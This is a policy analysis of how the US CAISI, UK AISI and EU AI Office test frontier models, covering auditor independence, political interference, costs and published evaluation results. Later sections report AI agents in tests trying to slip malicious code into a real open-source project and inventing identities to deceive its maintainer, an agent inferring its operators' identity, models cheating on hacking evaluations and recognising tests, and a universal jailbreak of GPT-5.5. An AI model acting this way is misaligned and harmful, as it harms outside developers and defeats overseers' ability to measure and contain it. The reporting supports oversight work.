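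The developer would still choose and pay its auditor, but it could choose only from CAISI's list. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods. State attorneys general could ask for all the reports. The public would see the developer's safety plan and its reports on new models, but not automatically the audits.

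The draft also protects auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they have audited. Without this protection, few firms might take the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the threat of a lawsuit helps make financial auditors careful, so CAISI would have to watch licensed auditors more closely to compensate.

Transformer reports that the draft would not require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations. Its sponsors have not introduced it, and a clause overriding state AI laws has left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

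The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so that developers no longer choose their own. An industry fee would pay for the system. The memo is right that developers choose most of their outside testers. But it exaggerates in saying that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by companies or by vendors they select, since government bodies in Britain and the United States also test models.

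The fee would be optional, which is the plan's main weakness. A developer that expected a harsh auditor could stay out, or leave after a bad report.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | Attorney general, by enforcing the act | A redacted report each year |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Nobody outside the company | Whatever the company releases |
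| Draft federal plan | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | CAISI | Little directly, as audits go to CAISI and interested states |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Clearinghouse | Depends on the final design |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that who chooses and pays an auditor can matter a lot. The state requires many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Traditionally, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator.

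In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories over two years, randomly placing 233 under a new audit system and leaving 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

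Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. Engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from using better firms.

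Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state.

The researchers changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment might have achieved much less without the repeat measurements. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory, which gave its owners a reason to care about an honest report. Particulates have a legal limit and a standard way of measuring them, but an honest AI auditor could still miss a dangerous ability because its staff didn't know how to draw it out.

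Even so, the experiment counts against most of the AI schemes, because Illinois, the accord and the draft federal plan all let the developer choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's old system did. CAISI's power to revoke licences and order extra audits would give some protection if CAISI could tell when an auditor was wrong. The clearinghouse comes closest to the system that worked, but random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. If only four firms can test frontier models well and three of them already advise the developer, only one is left to assign.

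### DualChem, a test built by a private company

CAISI can also outsource part of an evaluation, as it did with Scale AI on the DualChem chemistry benchmark. Scale had staff who could build tests, and the government knew more about the threats. FedScoop reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts then wrote 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked the questions.

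Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. With 600 questions, such scores have a margin of error of about four points from chance alone, so the test can separate models that a 50-question test could not. Models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected them to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they did not.

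The two sides worked under a cooperative research agreement, which allows an agency to contribute staff and equipment but not to pay its partner. This is a cheap way for CAISI to get a benchmark, but the two sides took 20 months to publish the results after announcing the partnership in February 2025.

Scale also has commercial interests in the subject, because AI developers are its customers and one of them, Meta, bought 49% of it in 2025. Scale keeps the questions private, but they could leak to developers. CAISI could reduce this risk by writing some of the questions itself and keeping them within government. If a model did much better on Scale's questions than on CAISI's, that would suggest Scale's had leaked.

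DualChem also leaves the government with the most difficult task, judging how much a model that scores 67% would help a beginner make a weapon. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. To do that, it needs chemists who understand the questions.

### The experts a government still needs

Trahan's office argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that private auditors are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can hire faster and pay more. But according to the same document, the bill would also raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year and let it pay experts more than the normal federal scale allows. The bill's sponsors evidently don't expect private auditors to replace public expertise.

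Auditors need a standard before they can audit a model. Illinois tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but testers have not yet agreed on how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task, or how much help with a biological weapon is too much. If the government doesn't decide, developers and their auditors will have to.

If private auditors evaluate AI, the government has to judge the auditors. American companies that sell shares to the public must have private auditors check their accounts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect those auditors. In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the board found that the auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions. It picks many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.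 But the firms made these mistakes despite having experience and detailed rules, and the board had about 900 staff to find them.

Finally, someone outside the auditing firm has to repeat doubtful tests. Suppose eight developers each have two audits a year, with ten important tests in each audit. If CAISI repeated two tests from every audit, and each test took a specialist three weeks, it would need about two full-time people. Running all 160 tests itself would take about ten. If an auditor got one of the ten tests wrong in each audit, CAISI would have a 20% chance of catching the error in any one audit and a 74% chance of catching at least one error across a developer's six audits over three years.

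Private auditors could save the government a lot of routine testing, but the two people who repeat the tests would have to be at least as skilled as the auditors. CAISI would also need other people to write standards, review licences and settle disputes over results. The auditors will recruit the same specialists, probably at higher salaries, and six companies plan to hire auditors this month.

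## Independence from developers and from political leaders

Even with enough skilled people to check every auditor's work, CAISI could be unable to report what they find. A developer can refuse to share its next model, and the White House can tell CAISI to keep its results private or replace its director. No statute protects CAISI against either, and with about 22 people it has little bargaining power.

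A larger budget would make an evaluation body somewhat more independent. A body that cannot afford secure computers has to test on the developer's machines, and one that needs new money every year has reason not to annoy the officials who propose its budget. But much of what happened to CAISI in 2026 could have happened at any budget.

### What is public about the testing agreements

CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

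NIST announced that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can test models before or after release, bring in evaluators from other agencies and work in classified settings. By May, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models.

NIST did not publish the agreements. Its announcement leaves out how many days CAISI gets with a model, whether CAISI may publish a finding over the developer's objection, and how much notice a company must give before withdrawing. The June executive order did little to fill these gaps. An earlier draft reportedly called for a 90-day review (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*), but the signed order allows at most 30 days. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*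 that many details of the new process remained confidential.

Britain's terms are no firmer. The memoranda that the government published with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are not legally binding. In practice, UK AISI also gets access to models that the public cannot buy. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in July 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol in configurations that were not on sale.

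| Term | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before and after release, with no announced minimum | Before and after release, with no announced minimum |
| Depth | Often reduced or removed safeguards | Some configurations that are not on sale |
| Right to publish | Not announced | Not announced, but it publishes some findings |
| Legal duty on the developer | None | None |

A developer that dislikes testing seldom has to refuse it outright. It can provide the model late, as Google did in 2025, when UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release. It can withhold the model's written reasoning or a version that does not refuse requests. It can also withdraw from testing altogether, though no case of this is publicly known.

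The threat of losing access to models can influence testers even if no company ever withdraws it. Suppose each critical report carries a 10% chance that the developer stops sharing its models. After seven such reports, there would be a 52% chance that at least one developer had stopped. A director who depends on five companies for access might soften a report to avoid that risk.

Developers also have reasons to keep cooperating with government testers. The testers find flaws that a company can fix before attackers discover them, and OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI in early June. One British case suggests that testers can publish bad news without losing access. During the July tests, AI agents tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The incident reflected badly on the AI Security Institute as well as on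 the models, but the institute published a report on it and was still testing the latest models in October.

### The announcement that disappeared

CAISI's announcement of the May agreements stayed online for less than a week. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reports that by 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately explain why. The text survives in a bulletin NIST emailed to subscribers, but the list of updates on CAISI's site, which runs to late 2026, has no entry for it.

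A dispute over who should control AI testing may explain the removal. That month, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a third side, officials who wanted lighter rules for industry. The timing fits, but nobody in government has confirmed a connection.

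The agreements seem to have survived, since Transformer reported in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models. But the announcement was the fullest official description of their terms, so outsiders would struggle to tell if those terms changed.

### CAISI's leadership in 2026

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI director after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the government had labelled it a supply chain risk. A director who used to work for a developer can have a conflict of interest, as a secondee can. But officials knew where Burns had worked when they appointed Burns, and could have kept the new director out of decisions about Anthropic.

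Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, took over that month. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, science director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI, according to a report in The Information that Reuters relayed in October.

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out an executive order that President Trump had signed a week earlier. Gizmodo's summary of the story names Cairncross as one of those officials. The pause came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and to share its results within government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

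Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that outside researchers build on its findings and businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). He welcomed the National Security Agency's involvement but pointed out that the executive order lets the agency's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. ABC News reported that by August, Congress was asking about the missing reports.

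Fall's resignation became public on 20 July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, took over temporarily and that Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks. In early November Raman was still doing both jobs. A department official also said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start. If so, CAISI's only permanent director between April and early November served for four days.

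Under the plan that Reuters relayed on 12 October, three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts probably describe the same change, but both rely on anonymous sources and neither establishes whether the three officials have moved.

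### What CAISI stopped publishing

The Associated Press story also states, too broadly, that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. On 17 July, 38 days after the pause became public, NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). NIST's list of updates shows that CAISI then published an assessment of GLM-5.3, a joint test with UK AISI of the hacking ability of Kimi K3 (another Chinese model), guidance on AI incidents, and its draft guide to measuring uplift.

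The list contains no assessment devoted to an American model since late 2024, when CAISI and UK AISI published joint tests, so the gap began long before June. Every later report on the list about a named model concerns a Chinese one and includes American models only for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, compared that model with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which had been out for several months.

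CAISI had no regular series of reports on American models, so the June instruction didn't end one. The instruction may have blocked reports that CAISI was preparing. It may also have covered Chinese models at first, since NIST's list shows no model assessment between early May and mid-July. The public evidence doesn't confirm either possibility.

Developers may be partly responsible for the lack of public reports on American models. CAISI can download Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, but it gets unreleased American models under agreements that may restrict what it publishes. Outsiders cannot tell whether a report is missing because of a company's terms, a White House instruction or a shortage of staff. Whatever the reason, a US agency now publicly evaluates only foreign competitors' models, so buyers abroad could reasonably suspect that it wants to help American companies,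 even if every test is sound.

### The Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions

Anthropic at first limited Mythos, its model with advanced hacking ability, to selected organizations that would look for security flaws. In June it released a public version with more safeguards. The administration then imposed export controls on Mythos and its sister model Fable, which forced Anthropic to suspend access. The government later let the company restore access. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

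CAISI should have been central to these decisions, because they depended on what the models could do, but Transformer reports that it was only peripherally involved. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly briefed officials on the model's abilities. The Commerce Department formally decided to block the models, but according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

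Politico listed seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of them from CAISI, and Transformer repeats that list. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House adviser argued for terms that industry would prefer. Much less is public about GPT-5.6, including what CAISI tested and found.

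CAISI's findings appear to have had little influence. The evidence for this comes mainly from one outlet, Transformer, which relies partly on unnamed sources and whose main funder also funds AI safety work. Transformer also notes that the developers credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none in their safety reports on these models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because CAISI may have reported flaws privately or in classified form.

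Officials may have had good reasons to overrule CAISI. A test can show that a model finds software flaws faster than most experts, but someone must still weigh that danger against the harm of cutting off hospitals and software companies that use the model for defence. Elected leaders and their appointees should make that choice, but they should see the test results first and afterwards say how those results affected the decision. No public record shows whether the administration restored access because Anthropic had improved its safeguards, because further tests were reassuring, or because Anthropic had won the support of influential people.

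### Two views of the White House link

Critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute findings to please the tech industry. The Burns case suggests that politics could also work against a company. A White House that dislikes a company could ask for harsher tests of its models or publish only the embarrassing results. Cairncross's role is the most specific cause for concern because he reportedly helped order the pause in publication and would now supervise three of CAISI's senior officials.

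Others argue that CAISI would gain prominence and perhaps money. The Mythos decision supports the claim about prominence. White House officials shaped it while CAISI's testers worked for a bureau inside the Commerce Department, and an unnamed official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce prompted the move. Testers who report to Kratsios would be more likely to take part in the next such decision. The argument about money is weaker so far, because Congress sets CAISI's budget and had not raised it by early December.

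British experience suggests that closeness to political leaders doesn't by itself prevent honest reporting. UK AISI belongs to a government department, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. It has worked under three prime ministers and still publishes findings about the leading American models. It has no founding statute, so its publishing depends on ministers continuing to allow it.

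Moving closer to the White House will probably give CAISI more influence and less independence. An informal arrangement makes that tradeoff worse, because Raman remains responsible on paper for decisions that others may be making. If the reporting line were formal, Congress could ask the officials in charge what they had changed in a report.

### Legal protections and what they cost

A founding statute would stop a president from abolishing CAISI or rewriting its duties by order. The idea has support on the right as well as the left. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wants Congress to protect CAISI from "political turnover" (Mahmood, 2026, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*). A statute can also restrict CAISI's work, and Mahmood wants it to bar diversity-related activities. Depending on the wording, that might prevent CAISI from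 testing whether a model treats some groups worse than others.

The case of inspectors general shows that a statute alone can do little to protect independence. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before dismissing an inspector general, but President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without doing so. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) also accuse the administration of depriving the remaining offices of resources.

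Fixed terms for directors also offer weak protection. In August 2025 the president dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, less than halfway through a four-year term. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal. CAISI's director ranks lower, so Congress may have more freedom to restrict dismissal from that post, but a court would probably have to decide.

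The bureau published its next jobs report, which was also weak, on schedule. The bureau follows a public calendar, so any delay would have been obvious. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's scientific journal had no comparable protection. Political appointees had usually stayed out of its editing, but only by custom. CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal* describes how that custom broke down, affecting papers that included a study of bird flu in two indoor cats.

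Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release. CAISI could withhold dangerous details, but would have to disclose that it had tested the model and what kind of information it was leaving out. Officials could still withhold too much by citing national security. Even so, a duty to publish would probably protect CAISI's independence more than a fixed term for its director, because firing one person could not undo it. It would also help CAISI deal with developers, since CAISI could tell them that the law required it to publish.

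A duty to respond would address what went wrong with Mythos. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the transportation secretary must answer each one made to the department in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. Congress could require the same of any official who blocks or clears a model that CAISI has tested.

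The idea of separating testing from trade promotion predates CAISI. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text did not expect the change to alter how the agency worked, and it did not stop the FAA from relying too heavily on Boeing twenty years later. CAISI's conflict is sharper because Lutnick told it to test companies' models while also serving as the companies' main contact in government and helping defend them against "unnecessary" foreign regulation. Congress could give the last two jobs to another part of Commerce.

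Moving CAISI to another department might only replace one conflict of interest with another. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of War, which buys AI and has been in a dispute with Anthropic, or the Department of Energy, which has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The bill to write CAISI into law calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into a standalone agency within the department.

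None of these measures would make a developer hand over a model. That requires a legal right of access, which the EU AI Office has, and people to enforce it. The table gives rough costs at $456,000 a person, a figure derived from IFP's method. The assumptions are eight public reports a year, with three extra weeks of work on each; four people to enforce access; and eight to do the legal, payroll and purchasing work that a separate agency could no longer share with NIST.

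| Protection | Main threat it addresses | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Abolition or new duties by order | None |
| Fixed term for the director | Sudden dismissal | None |
| Duty to publish | Suppressed findings | About $230,000 |
| Duty to respond | Decisions that ignore the tests | A little staff time in other departments |
| No promotional duties | Pressure to favour industry | None |
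| Legal right of access | Developers that delay or withdraw | About $1.8 million |
| Separate agency | Interference from the parent department | About $3.6 million |

CAISI could not afford the last two on $10 million a year without cutting a large share of its testing. The others would cost almost nothing, so a tight budget doesn't explain why CAISI lacks them. Congress is still negotiating the 2027 spending bills and could make publication a condition of CAISI's funding without passing a separate law.

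## What the US, UK and EU bodies have managed to evaluate

The tests that the three AI bodies have published are the best evidence of what their money, staff and legal powers can achieve. The British institute has published detailed tests of several leading American models. CAISI has published careful assessments of Chinese models but very little about American ones. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but it is not publicly known to have tested a frontier model.

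### British tests of American models

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. Its budget of £66 million a year also pays for policy staff and research grants. AISI describes itself on its home page as "scaling quickly", although it listed no open technical posts in November 2026.

The AI Security Institute says its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. By then it had tested more than 30 models. In early 2024 the best models completed about a tenth of the hacking tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience, and by late 2025 they completed about half. The institute also found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, though this was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for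 a model released six months later.

UK AISI's clearest account of a single model is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes two kinds of test on a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In one, capture-the-flag, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

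The second kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated network with flaws built into it. A range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over completely. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

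Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck on the office computers that lead to the controls, so the test showed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of the same model. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in three of ten.

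Ten attempts can show that an attack is possible, but they give only a rough estimate of its success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 60%. Two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had completed that range before.

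The institute has struggled to keep its tests hard enough for the newest models. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. Only six of the tasks behind these estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate how long a task the best models can handle.

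The institute's ranges have a similar problem, because nobody defends the simulated networks and the model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it says can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The institute can't test that claim on a range without defenders. It is building harder ranges with active defences, but its experience is evidence against IFP's expectation that tests will last for many years.

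### GPT-5.5's safeguards

The institute also tests whether a determined user can get past a model's refusals. Its researchers spent six hours developing a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests. This one worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including those with several steps.

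OpenAI responded by updating its safeguards several times. A configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming that the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The test therefore served the main purpose of testing before release, which is to prompt changes, but the public doesn't know whether the changes were enough. A short repeat test after release would have settled this, if OpenAI had agreed to it.

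### From an accident to a new test

In July, agents being tested by UK AISI tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. This was possible because the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, as its *Incident Report* explains. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the institute's technical report, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. The attempts to insert malicious code failed, and the institute knows of no harm. On 4 August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported similar cases from another tester.

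The institute had already seen signs that its test environments could leak. In April it reported that an agent inside one had worked out the institute's name and inferred a human operator's identity. On 1 October it described security changes and the work that remained. An agency that tests dangerous abilities needs engineers to contain the models as well as engineers to test them, and staffing estimates based only on the number of tests can leave out the containment engineers.

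The institute soon built an evaluation based on the July accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, contains the results. The institute placed Astra in a simulated hacking challenge where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

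When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). These included writing harmful code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive its developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Testers can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by writing clearer instructions.

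Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified real mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it recognised that the targets were fake, the 12% would be much weaker evidence of its behaviour on real networks. The institute warns against relying on that explanation because, in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting. The institute was running more experiments on how much the suspicion affects Astra's behaviour.

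The institute also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research without being told to, and found no cases. The card's section on these tests doesn't mention how long the institute had, or any change to the model in response. According to that section, Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had three days. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was safe, because the testing time was so short and the model often recognised tests.

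### The thin public record on chemistry and biology

Most of the institute's public results from 2026 concern hacking or whether models behave as intended. Its blog has two posts labelled "Chem-Bio" from that year, both dated 26 October. One study examined whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes open-weight protein models (which anyone can download) safer. It did, but the protection might not survive further training by a user. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, which matters because some scientists restrict access to such tools for safety.

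Neither post focuses on a named frontier model. The institute may well have run many such tests without publishing the results, since details of how a model helps with a biological weapon would also help someone trying to make one. But outsiders have much less basis for judging its work on biology than its work on hacking.

### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026. It does not publish a headcount, but Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. If that comparison uses the institute's 100 or so technical staff, CAISI has at most about 33 people, which fits the 22 to 33 its budget would support under IFP's cost assumptions. That upper limit would be higher if Transformer counted all of the institute's staff.

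In its first large public assessment of Chinese models, in 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it found that the DeepSeek models performed worse and were less cost-effective. In 2026 CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and it assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI.

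For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai couldn't see the questions or change the model during the test. Staff repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that they had set the model up correctly, and used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower. Both steps guard against accidentally underrating a foreign model.

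CAISI then compared GLM-5.2 with American models in several subjects. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
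| PortBench | Rewrite software in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software problems | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics test no longer distinguishes these models. On the software tests, GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but 36 points behind on PortBench. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so its problems may be in models' training data, while CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private. The tests also measure different skills, which could explain part of the difference between the two results. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

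Private tests therefore seem to be one of the most useful things a public body can build, and NIST is making more of them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

CAISI's results on GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known methods for hijacking an AI agent worked on it, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI would probably have left out these favorable findings if it only wanted to discredit Chinese developers.

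CAISI finished the assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2's release, and NIST published it nine days later. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four weeks later. CAISI's small team assessed the new model too, but each report describes the developer's latest model for only a few weeks.

### Two governments testing the same models

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately in July. It gave the model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI had reached the same conclusion with different tests. This agreement is probably the best public evidence that both bodies can test hacking ability well.

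GLM-5.2 did less well on the longer attack, "The Last Ones", where it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Once a leading closed model appears, software companies and hospitals therefore have roughly four to seven months to fix their systems before attackers can download a model with similar abilities. The institute did not try hard to improve the open models' results, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

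UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and published their results within a week of its release on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

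Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers ran only a selection of cyber tests, and the assessment doesn't cover biology, mathematics or resistance to hijacking. Publishing partial results was still sensible, because Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within four days and a warning after the release would have been less useful.

A model's score can depend on how the test is set up. CAISI's report gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment, published six days later, gave it 24% and did not explain the difference. Chance could account for some of the difference, but the testers may also have run the benchmark slightly differently. If a rule treated models scoring above 22% as dangerous, for example, GLM-5.2 would have counted as dangerous under the joint assessment but not under CAISI's report.

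Cheating by models, the subject of CAISI's blog guidance, also affects scores. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a body without the staff to read transcripts will overrate some models. UK AISI has released free software, Transect, to help evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation of it.

### CAISI's unpublished tests and the credit it gets

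CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's list of updates includes only a few assessments of named models. CAISI's published reports therefore cover only a small part of its testing.

The GLM-5.2 assessment shows some of the rest, because its appendix includes scores for the restricted Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI tested versions without outer safeguards, such as separate software that blocks dangerous requests, but the models still had the refusals their developers had trained into them. CAISI may therefore have underestimated what these models could do, though by less than if it had tested the public versions.

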